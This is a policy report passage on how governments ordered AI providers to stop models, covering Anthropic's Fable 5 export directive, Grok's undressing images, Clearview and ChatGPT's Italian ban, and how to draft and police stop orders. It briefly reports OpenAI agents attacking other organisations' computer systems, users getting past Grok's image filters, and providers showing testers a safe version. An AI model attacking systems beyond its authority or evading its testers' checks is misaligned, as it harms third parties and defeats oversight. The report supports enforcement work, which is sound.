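Providers that disobeyed could have faced severe penalties. For each violation, the Commerce Department's main export control law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows a civil penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A court can punish a wilful violation with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The department can also take away a company's right to export.

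Nobody knows how officials would count violations by an AI provider. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. If officials counted each foreign customer as one violation, serving 1,000 of them could cost the provider $300 million.

The company also had other reasons to avoid a fight. Bove notes that it relied on federal contracts and was preparing to go public, and that open hostility with the government could have interfered with both. Even so, Politico had reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. If those requests came before the directive, as seems likely, the company refused to withdraw the model when asked but withdrew it within hours of being ordered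 to.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after almost 19 days offline.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to future models, along with computing power to test them.

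Anthropic restored service after the government lifted the order, so this was a reinstatement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic mentioned no conditions for lifting the order in its account of the letter, so the company and the government apparently had to work them out while the models were offline.

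### Grok's image tool and the first national blocks

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and its chatbot, Grok, is available through its own app and website and on Musk's social network, X. On 29 December 2025, X users gained the ability to edit any image on the network with Grok, and many used it to undress people in photographs without their consent.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted to X over the next 11 days. About 65% were sexualised, and 101 of them appeared to show children, according to PPC Land (2026). The group therefore estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. These estimates do not show how many of the images depicted real people who had not consented.

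xAI responded with a series of restrictions. It strengthened its filters against sexualised images of children around 4 January, and limited image generation to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January, X announced measures to stop its Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Two days later, the Guardian reported that it could still make videos of real women stripping to bikinis and post them on X. The company said that it introduced a worldwide block on 20 January.

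Indonesia blocked access to Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, saying that X had introduced the required safety measures. After X described its measures in a letter, Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February and warned that it could block Grok again.

The blocks may have put pressure on xAI, but it was also facing public outrage and investigations elsewhere, so its new restrictions cannot be attributed to the blocks alone. Both governments may have accepted the company's assurances too soon. In tests that ended on 28 January, Reuters journalists submitted photographs of themselves to Grok and obtained sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts (Dias, 2026, *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes*). The journalists may not have been testing from Indonesia or Malaysia, where the restrictions may have worked better.

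### From a recommendation to an order in Brazil

As a first step, Brazil's federal prosecutors, consumer protection agency and data protection agency (ANPD) jointly recommended on 20 January that X stop Grok from producing sexualised images of children, or of adults without their consent. Barbosa and Romani (2026), in *Brazil issues recommendation for X to tackle fake sexualized content through Grok*, reported that the three bodies could take further measures if X refused.

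ANPD had already tested the free version of Grok between 9 and 16 January, using photographs of one of its officials. When testers asked for nude images of a named person without supplying a photograph, Grok blurred the results and blocked downloads. But when they uploaded a photograph of the official, Grok showed the official in different clothes and a sexualised setting. ANPD (2026) concluded that the safeguards were inadequate and that the failure was probably structural.

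X's Brazilian subsidiary replied that it had no technical or legal means of controlling Grok, which xAI operated. It had also argued that the Grok account on X was like any other user's account. X said it had removed 5,300 posts and suspended 730 accounts, and that the worldwide block was in place. But it acknowledged that users had found ways around earlier safeguards, sometimes with requests that looked harmless.

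Brazilian officials did not accept this. Their technical teams ran further tests and found that the problem persisted. On 11 February, the three bodies ordered X to stop the function immediately. As Dias explains, X had five days to prove that it had put safeguards in place and had to send monthly reports on the posts it removed and the accounts it suspended. If the problem continued, X could face daily fines and legal action.

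Because the tests came before the order, these findings show only that X had not done everything in the January recommendation, which was not binding, and not that X disobeyed the order. The order also dealt with X's earlier replies, in which the authorities found that X had not supplied evidence for its claims, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat*. According to its monitoring plan, ANPD has since begun collecting information from AI applications and app stores generally on how they prevent intimate images made without permission.

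X had reason to take Brazil's threats seriously. In 2024, it refused to obey Supreme Court orders to suspend certain accounts, and the court blocked the network in Brazil. X returned in October 2024 after it had paid its fines and complied. The court had also taken money for the fines from the accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, which makes the subsidiary's argument about separate companies less useful in Brazil.

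### The Amsterdam court order

In the Netherlands, Offlimits, a charity that fights online sexual abuse, wrote to X and xAI on 4 February demanding that they stop Grok from undressing people without consent and from producing child sexual abuse material. The companies did not reply until after Offlimits had begun court proceedings. On 6 March, their lawyers categorically denied that Grok could produce either kind of image.

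Offlimits tested that claim on 9 March by using Grok to generate a sexualised video from a photograph of a real person. Grok did not check for consent. The companies repeated the charity's requests and said that the version of Grok built into X refused them. They also told the court that no provider could guarantee complete success and that they should not be penalised for what malicious users did, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026).

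The judge ruled for Offlimits on 26 March. Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) notes that the companies contradicted themselves by claiming both that such images were impossible to make and that they could not be completely prevented. It was also unclear why the new measures covered the website and X but apparently not the separate Grok app. The judge held that xAI was the right party to prevent unlawful images because it controlled how Grok worked, even if users typed the requests.

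The Dutch court's order prohibits xAI from producing non-consensual sexualised images that undress people living in the Netherlands, and from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material there. It also prohibits two companies that run X from offering Grok on the network while the violations continue. Each company had to explain in writing how it had complied, and Jahangir (2026) reported in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that they had ten working days to do so.

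The judgment sets a separate penalty for each of the three companies of 100,000 euros a day, up to 10 million euros, a cap each would reach after 100 days of disobedience. Together they could owe 300,000 euros a day and 30 million in total. Some summaries omit that the penalty applies to each company separately.

PPC Land cites an estimate that X earned $1.25 billion from advertising in 2025, or about $3.4 million a day. The combined daily penalty is roughly a tenth of that. X could have obeyed without closing the network, and it probably earned only a small part of its advertising income from the banned function, so the comparison does not show that the penalty was too low.

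The court's ban on undressing people in photographs covers only residents of the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) argues that it applies worldwide in practice because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. xAI can be sure of obeying the order only if it can identify Dutch residents or blocks the function for everyone. Anthropic faced a similar problem with nationality and withdrew its models from all users.

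It is unclear whether any penalty fell due or whether the companies appealed. The order was enforceable immediately, so an appeal would not by itself have suspended it. Any penalty would go to Offlimits, which gives the charity an unusual incentive to keep testing Grok.

### Grok after the order

In June, an investigation found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, months after xAI had pledged to improve its safeguards (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). This suggests xAI had not cleaned up its service, but does not prove that the company breached the Dutch order. Users could have made some of the images before March, and the women may not have lived in the Netherlands.

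The dispute also spread to other courts. The city of Baltimore and three teenagers from Tennessee had already filed lawsuits in March. In July, Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Virginia and Oregon sued in November, alleging that weak safeguards had let users make sexualised images without consent (Outlook India, 2026, *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'*).

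xAI went to court too. In July it sued a man in South Carolina whom it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first such case against a user. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, noted that xAI was meanwhile facing lawsuits that held the company responsible. Later that month, it challenged an American state's law against AI-generated nude images made without consent, arguing that the law violated free speech, according to Rochefort (2026), in *xAI attaque en justice l'État qui veut empêcher Grok de dénuder*.

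xAI's decisions to sue a user and challenge a law suggest that it had not accepted the Dutch court's view of who was responsible. Both actions are lawful, and neither shows that xAI disobeyed an order.

### Clearview AI in Europe

Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media. Police use its software to identify people by comparing a new photograph with this collection. Several European regulators have ruled that Clearview breaks the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, because it uses people's faces without a legal basis.

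Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview 20 million euros in 2022, and the Netherlands announced a fine of 30.5 million euros in 2024. The regulators also ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in their countries. Britain imposed a similar order and a fine of about £7.5 million in 2022.

France's case went furthest. Its regulator, CNIL, told Clearview in November 2021 to stop within two months and received no reply. In October 2022, CNIL fined Clearview and gave it two more months to stop collecting data about people in France and delete what it had. After that, Clearview would owe 100,000 euros for each day it failed to comply. The company sent no proof that it had complied, and in 2023 CNIL demanded a further 5.2 million euros in overdue penalties.

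The Dutch regulator found that Clearview had not stopped its violations after the investigation began, and threatened further penalties of up to 5.1 million euros. It also said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable.

Clearview disputes that European law applies to it. In response to the Dutch fine, it said it had no office or customers in the European Union and called the decision unenforceable. Not selling to European police limits its business but does not satisfy an order to stop collecting Europeans' photographs.

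The company may also be unable to obey without changing how it works. In a similar Canadian case, it argued that it could not tell from a photograph whether the person was in Canada. But it could stop collecting photographs whose origin it cannot establish, so not obeying is partly a choice about cost.

European regulators have struggled to collect their fines from Clearview. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb said the regulators had found no way to enforce their fines and bans against the company. Noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who might fear arrest while travelling more than a fine in a country where the company has no assets.

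In Britain, Clearview appealed, and a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction because the company served foreign police and security agencies. A higher tribunal reversed the main part of that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back. At the start of 2026, the British case was unfinished and Clearview had several European orders against it.

Clearview was more cooperative in the United States. In 2022, it settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the country. American courts can reach its managers and bank accounts, which could explain the difference. But the settlement let Clearview keep selling to most police forces, its main customers, so it gave up much less than European regulators demanded.

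### ChatGPT in Italy

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that it was temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had recently had a data breach. The authority also objected that the company had no clear legal basis for using personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and risked a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

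OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately and offered refunds to paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company thought it was following all privacy laws but would defer to the Italian government.

On 12 April, the authority published conditions for lifting the ban, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users to confirm their age. It also had to submit a plan for stronger age checks later. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after about four weeks, and the authority welcomed the changes while continuing its investigation.

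In December 2024, the authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros for its earlier handling of personal data and other violations. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. OpenAI had therefore resumed service and regained its Italian users before the authority decided whether it had broken the law.

Some people in Italy kept using ChatGPT during the ban. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found that use of tools that bypass internet blocks increased. These users were evading OpenAI's restriction, so their activity does not show that the company disobeyed.

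### Comparing the responses

| Case | Legal force | Provider's response | What checks found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, United States | Binding directive | Disabled both models for everyone that day | Government researchers tested the new safeguards | Lawful return after almost 19 days |
| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia | Access blocked nationally | Described new safeguards | Tests elsewhere still produced sexualised images | Blocks lifted within about three weeks |
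| Grok, Brazil | Recommendation, then binding order | Added restrictions and denied that its local company controlled Grok | Function still worked before the order | Compliance after the order unclear |
| Grok, Netherlands | Court order with a daily penalty | Said its safeguards already worked | Function still worked before the order | Compliance after the order unclear |
| Clearview, France | Binding order with a daily penalty | Sent no proof that it had stopped | Regulator found non-compliance | 5.2 million euros in overdue penalties |
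| ChatGPT, Italy | Binding temporary ban | Blocked Italian users almost immediately | Regulator accepted the first changes | Lawful return after about four weeks |

Clearview's conduct in France is the only officially established case of disobedience, but CNIL, the French regulator, inferred it from the company's failure to prove compliance. This was closer to open defiance than to resumption, because nothing suggests that Clearview ever stopped. The Dutch regulator's finding also points to a continuing violation, but it came before the threatened penalties could fall due.

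xAI's compliance in the Grok case is disputed and was probably partial. The company made real changes, and tests showed that they did not fully work, but those tests came before the Brazilian and Dutch orders. Anthropic and OpenAI both complied. None of the four cases clearly shows a provider stopping a service under an order and then resuming it without permission.

The five causes of resumption help explain some of the differences. All four companies disagreed with at least part of the case against them, but Anthropic and OpenAI stopped first and argued while their services were offline, so a legal dispute does not by itself lead to disobedience. Clearview rejected the regulators' authority, and xAI argued that its users were responsible.

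xAI could more plausibly have been unable to comply than the companies that switched off a whole service. A filter has to recognise countless ways of asking for the same image, so some requests may get through even if the provider is trying to block them. But xAI could have disabled the editing of photographs of people until its filters worked. Keeping the function available was a commercial choice, so profit probably mattered more than the technical difficulty.

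Violations were also easier to detect in some cases than in others. Millions of users would have noticed if Fable 5 or ChatGPT had returned, and anyone with an account could test Grok. European regulators cannot easily see whose photographs are in Clearview's database, so proof from the company matters a great deal. Clearview also had the least to lose in Europe, where it had no customers or office. Even a rich company can be in that position, because it is just as hard to collect from if its assets are abroad.

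### Why these cases cannot rank the sanctions

Clearview received the largest fines of the four and obeyed least, while OpenAI blocked ChatGPT before it had been fined. This does not show that fines encourage defiance. Regulators imposed many of Clearview's penalties because it had not cooperated, and it had little in Europe for them to seize. We can infer little from the size of its fines about what a similar company with European customers and a European bank account would do.

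The orders also demanded different things. OpenAI could comply by blocking one country, while Clearview would have had to identify and delete photographs of millions of people. Anthropic could resume service quickly once it had added a classifier and the government had approved. A harsher penalty for Clearview or a lighter one for Anthropic might not have changed how either company responded.

Companies often faced several pressures at once. xAI restricted Grok during a public outcry, two national blocks and the first official investigations, all within three weeks. Anthropic faced possible export penalties while planning to sell shares and trying to repair its relationship with the government. We cannot tell how either company would have responded to only one of these pressures.

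These cases are also well known because the providers or the disputes were famous. A small company that obeys an order may attract no reporters, and one that secretly restarts a model may never get caught. The proportion of these four companies that obeyed therefore doesn't show how often AI providers obey in general.

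## Writing and policing a stop order for an AI model

When xAI restricted Grok's image tool, the new limits covered its website and X but apparently not the separate Grok app. A regulator can prevent such gaps by stating exactly what must stop. It also needs a suitable legal power, a penalty that continues to deter, a way to tell whether the model is back in service, and conditions for restoring it lawfully. No studies compare different stop orders for AI models, so much of the advice on these steps is inferred from other industries.

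Suppose a model called Heron 3 can copy anyone's voice from a short recording, and fraudsters use it to phone people and impersonate their relatives. A regulator decides to stop the model.

### What the order covers

| What the regulator stops | What stays available | How the service could come back |
|---|---|---|
| One version, Heron 3 | Every other version | The provider releases Heron 3.1 with the same fault |
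| Heron 3 and all models derived from it | Models the provider trained separately | The provider denies that a new model is derived from Heron 3 |
| One function, copying real voices | Everything else Heron 3 does | Users find requests that get past the filter |
| One route, such as the provider's app | Access through partners and cloud companies | Customers switch to another route |
| One user's account | The service for everyone else | The user opens a new account |

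A court has already used the narrowest option, which is to block one user's account. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep blocking the account of a man accused of using ChatGPT to harass his ex-girlfriend, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Such an order does not affect other users, but it would not help against Heron 3 because many fraudsters use it.

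An order that names only one version of a model is easy to get around. A provider can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new data) much faster than it can train a new one. The fine-tuned model can have a new name and give slightly different answers but keep the banned ability.

Bringing back a stopped AI model under a new name or after fine-tuning resembles re-entry in the trucking industry. The Texas bus company that returned under a Spanish translation of its old name kept its address and phone number. A renamed or fine-tuned model likewise keeps most or all of its "weights", the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. US trucking officials weigh 13 factors when deciding whether one company continues another. An AI regulator could similarly consider where the new model's weights came from, how closely its answers match the old model's, when it appeared and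 whether the provider moved the same customers to it.

That is an inference from trucking, and the comparison is imperfect because AI providers have good reasons to build each model on the last one. Building on an earlier model is therefore poor evidence of evasion. The regulator could apply the order to every model derived from Heron 3 but exempt any that the provider shows to be free of the fault. The provider would then bear the burden of proof, as a new trucking company does when it is screened.

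Trademark law offers a guide to wording a stop order. In February 2026, a federal judge barred OpenAI from using the name "cameo", or any confusingly similar mark, for features of its video generator Sora, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). That wording covers near copies without listing them. An order against an AI model should define similarity by what the model does, because its name is the easiest thing to change.

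The order also needs to cover every service that offers the model. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that Grok came in three variants and that none of X's three annual reports on the risks of its network mentioned Grok. A provider that decides for itself which services an order covers might leave one out in the same way. The regulator could require the provider to list every app, cloud platform and business partner that offers the model, then send a copy of the order to each company involved.

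Finally, the regulator must decide whether the provider's own staff can keep using the model. Internal use of Heron 3 would do little harm, since the fraudsters are outside the company. But if the danger were that a model might attack other computers on its own, stopping only public access could leave much of the risk in place.

### Weights that anyone can download

Some providers publish their models' weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers, fine-tune it and pass on copies, so the provider cannot switch those copies off.

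The European Union's AI Act defines "recall" of an AI system to include returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. "Withdrawal" means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available (Future of Life Institute, *Article 3*). These definitions cover AI systems, but the Commission's power to have a model withdrawn or recalled uses the same words. An order should therefore say what the provider must do. It can require the provider to turn off a model that runs only on its own servers or, if the weights have been published, to remove the official download and ask other websites to delete their copies.

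Removing copies may still slow the model's spread. The shutdown of the piracy site Megaupload suggests that deleting stored weights would slow it more than deleting links to them. But the inference is weak, because Megaupload held a huge number of files, while one person can put a single model back online.

Prevention matters more for AI models than for other services. A regulator that acts a week after a model is published may be too late, because others may have copied it, so regulators need the power to delay a release. If a stranger runs a copy, the regulator should not treat this as the provider resuming service, because the provider can only be responsible for what it still controls.

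### The European Commission's powers

The AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks. National authorities enforce much of the Act, but only the Commission enforces these rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

The Commission can start by demanding documents and information from a provider under the European Commission's *Article 91*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that it sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers in late August. If the answers are not enough to judge whether a provider is complying, officials can test the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets them demand access to the model, including its source code.

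The power closest to a stop order is in the European Commission's *Article 93*, which lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 15 million euros or, for providers with worldwide annual turnover above 500 million euros, 3% of that turnover.

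On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen, the Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. It may have known and chosen not to tell reporters, but officials cannot police an order without this information.

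Before the European Commission can fine a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The same regulation lets the Commission act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. It can then order interim measures before it opens a case, and these can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a "prima facie" finding, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show a breach. The regulation came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

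Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures. A provider could therefore argue that the Commission has to prove some other breach before fining it for ignoring an interim order. Officials could reduce this risk by making a request under Article 93 alongside the interim order.

Full enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land. A provider might therefore claim that a new release is just an update of an old model, whereas in the usual renaming problem the provider claims that an old model is new.

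The Commission's AI Office also has sole responsibility for AI systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, so one office can deal with both a chatbot and the model behind it. Digital Policy Alert dates this change to 2 August 2026. The change should make it harder for a provider to behave well in one country and badly in another, as some American firms did with workplace safety, though this too is an inference.

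### Whether the Commission can charge by the day

In a sentence about how to set the amount of a penalty, Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", the EU's term for a penalty that grows over time. But the article expressly authorises only fines, and gives no daily rate or cap. The implementing regulation also mentions periodic penalties in its rules on time limits, but does not specify when the Commission can impose them.

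The Commission probably cannot charge a daily penalty when a provider ignores a request to withdraw a model, although a court might read the law differently. The Commission can still impose a larger fine for a longer breach. A provider also gains little by waiting, since the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing breach those five years start only when the breach ends.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), covers online platforms and search engines and allows daily penalties. The Commission can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for example for ignoring interim measures. In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to the services that face the DSA's strictest rules, treating it as a search engine. OpenAI had reported more than 159 million users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million, according to BSS's *ChatGPT becomes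 first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI then had four months to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks of illegal content and harm to children.

The DSA is a poor substitute for a power to withdraw a model. The Commission can use it against ChatGPT as a service, but not directly against the underlying model inside another company's product. The DSA's strictest rules would not apply to Heron 3 if it had fewer than 45 million users in the EU.

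### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

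Neither law gives officials an equivalent of Article 93. A provider that published its framework, followed it and reported incidents could probably comply with both laws while still offering Heron 3. Officials who wanted to stop the model would need another legal basis.

States have other options. *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) notes that Illinois bars AI from independently providing mental health treatment, which amounts to a ban on one function. States can also use consumer protection law to make a company change its service or leave the state. But companies can challenge state restrictions in court, and federal law could override some of them.

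### Florida's request for an injunction

On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law, seeking an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land. The case went to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September because the federal court had no jurisdiction, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports.

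On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), it would require OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop misrepresenting its safety. The state also wants limits on the chatbot's human-like manner and on features that prolong conversations.

Uthmeier cited several incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked or broke into other organisations' computer systems, and argued that OpenAI had itself asked governments to restrain it. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for emergency order to halt ChatGPT development* that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. No ruling on the motion appears to have been reported by early December.

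In August 2025, a federal judge refused a similar request from Uthmeier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). He had asked the judge to order Snapchat, a messaging app, to keep children off its service, but the judge found that the Florida law behind the request was probably unconstitutional. The ruling is weak evidence of how the OpenAI case will go, because that case relies on different laws and is in a state court.

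Some of Florida's requests would be much easier to police than others. Investigators could check whether ChatGPT turns minors away by opening accounts while posing as children. To detect the development of a new model, the state would need company records, inspections or employees willing to talk, because training happens inside data centres. A ban on prolonging conversations would also have to define "prolonging" precisely, since a useful answer can keep someone talking too.

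The table compares the powers available under these laws.

| Law | Power to stop a model | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Services Act | Covers online services, not models as such | 6% of worldwide turnover, plus daily penalties |
| California's SB 53 | No express power | $1 million per violation |
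| New York's RAISE Act | No express power | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Florida's consumer protection law | A court can issue an injunction | $10,000 per violation |

### When a capped penalty runs out

The Amsterdam court set each company's penalty in the Grok case at 100,000 euros a day, up to 10 million. Suppose Heron 3's provider faces the same terms and makes 60,000 euros a day from the model. Disobeying the order would lose it 40,000 euros a day at first, but the penalty would reach its cap after 100 days, and the provider would make an overall profit if it could keep the model running for 167 days.

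| Days of disobedience | Profit so far | Penalty so far | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 million euros | 5 million euros | Loss of 2 million |
| 100 | 6 million euros | 10 million euros | Loss of 4 million |
| 167 | 10.02 million euros | 10 million euros | Gain of 20,000 |
| 365 | 21.9 million euros | 10 million euros | Gain of 11.9 million |

The penalty stops growing when it reaches its cap on day 100, but the provider keeps earning. The break-even point is the cap divided by the daily profit, or about 167 days here. A provider whose daily profit exceeds 100,000 euros gains from the first day.

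Raising the daily rate alone does not help for long. At 200,000 euros a day, the penalty would reach the 10 million euro cap on day 50, but the provider would still come out ahead after 167 days. Doubling the cap would delay that point to about 333 days.

These figures assume that the authorities collect the full penalty. With a 60% chance of collection, the expected penalty is 60,000 euros a day, the same as the profit. The provider would break even on average for the first 100 days and make 60,000 euros a day after that.

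The regulator or the court could remove the cap, although an unlimited penalty may be disproportionate if the order is wrong. Or it could schedule a hearing for about day 60 to decide whether to raise the penalty or cut off access to the model. The provider would then know from the start that it could not just wait for the penalty to reach its cap. The case for a hearing is an inference from the illegal online sellers who seemed readier to quit when they expected more action.

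Under the AI Act, a small provider fined 15 million euros once could earn it back from Heron 3 in 250 days. For a provider with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine would be 600 million, and the same profit would take over 27 years to cover it. The legal maximum is therefore high enough to deter a large provider from restarting a modest service, but whether it does depends on how quickly the Commission acts and how close to the maximum it is willing to go.

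### How many tests are enough

A regulator can see whether a provider still lists a model. If the order bans only one function, testers have to request the banned output and see whether they get it. A filter may block most requests but let some through, so a small number of tests may miss a violation.

If each test has a probability *p* of producing the banned output, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, testers need to run enough tests to bring (1 − *p*)ⁿ down to 5%.

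| Share of test prompts that produce the banned output | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Frequent failures take far fewer tests to detect. Reuters journalists obtained sexualised images from Grok in 29 of 43 attempts, and at that rate three attempts would have been enough to detect the problem. But rare failures can still do a lot of harm. If people made a million attempts a day to copy someone's voice with Heron 3, a failure rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 copies a day.

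A clean result does not prove that the function is gone. After 299 failed attempts, testers can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of prompts like theirs would work, but fraudsters may know better prompts. The tests must also be independent. If testers try 299 small variations on one sentence, a filter that blocks one will probably block the rest. Testers should vary the language, wording and type of recording, and include tricks that users share online.

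The regulator must also decide in advance what counts as a breach. The companies in the Grok case argued that no provider can guarantee complete success. If the order requires a complete block, one copied voice is a breach. If it allows a failure rate of up to 0.1%, one copied voice in 299 attempts is weak evidence of a breach, because a provider exactly at the limit would have a 26% chance of producing at least one. The testers would need a larger sample before accusing the provider.

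If the order withdraws a whole model, officials also need a way to tell whether Heron 4 is just Heron 3 under a new name. Before the withdrawal takes effect, they could record Heron 3's answers to several hundred unusual prompts and later put the same prompts to Heron 4. Closely matching answers would justify demanding the training records, though they would not prove that the models are the same, since a provider may train two models on similar data.

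### Testing without warning

Officials should run many of these tests from ordinary accounts, without telling the provider. An online service can easily treat accounts differently, so a provider that recognises the testers can give them a safe version and everyone else the banned one, much as Uber's Greyball software could hide the normal app from officials.

The European Commission cannot surprise a provider with a formal evaluation, because it must state its purpose and reasons when it demands access to a model under Article 92. It can require the provider to turn off logging that would record what the testers do. This hides the testers' prompts, but the provider still knows they are testing.

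Formal access is better for examining the model itself, while ordinary accounts are better for finding out what customers receive. With formal access, officials can ask for the weights, the computers that run the model and the same access as the provider's employees. They could then compare Heron 4's weights with Heron 3's instead of guessing from its answers.

Testers need to use ordinary accounts the way ordinary customers do, because a new account that asks for 299 voice copies in an hour is easy to spot. They could spread the prompts across 30 accounts over a week and mix them with everyday requests. They should use free and paid accounts, connect from several places, and also test the model through partners that offer it. Spreading out the tests delays detection of a violation by a few days, so officials might combine a small daily check with a larger weekly one.

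Some tests need legal clearance, since investigators may break the law if they try to generate sexual images of children, and copying a voice without consent could also cause legal problems. They can often use volunteers, as ANPD did with one of its own officials. Each time a test produces prohibited output, they should save the prompt, output, time and account so that a second tester can try to repeat the result and a court can check the evidence.

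### Conditions for bringing the model back

The provider needs to know from the start how to get the order lifted, something Anthropic apparently did not know. For Heron 3, the order could require the provider to explain the fault, fix it and pass an independent test. To pass, the model might have to produce no copied voices in 2,995 varied attempts, some by people skilled at getting past filters.

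The regulator should approve a specific version of the model and store a hash of its weights. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so officials can later check whether the provider is running the approved weights. They also need to record the filters and settings, because a provider can restore a banned function by weakening a filter without touching the weights.

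The model could return in stages, first to customers with a clear need and then to the public. Officials should test it again from ordinary accounts as soon as each stage begins. They could keep the original penalty suspended for a year in case the violation recurs. This last suggestion is an inference from the American nursing homes that improved just long enough to escape a sanction.

The timing of later checks is even less certain. The Chinese power plants took two to three months to relapse fully, but a provider can weaken a filter in minutes. Regulators should therefore test again on set dates and also whenever the provider updates the model, changes its safeguards or adds a partner.

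EU law provides some support for this. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers to take measures against that risk, the Commission can make the promise binding under Article 93. The Commission can also reopen a closed case that might have led to a fine if the provider breaks such a promise, if the provider's information was misleading, or if the model's risks change significantly.

### If the order is a mistake

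Urgent orders rest on incomplete evidence, so some will be wrong. A provider can lose customers within days, and winning in court a year later will not bring them back. If Anthropic was right that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, taking Fable 5 offline did little for security.

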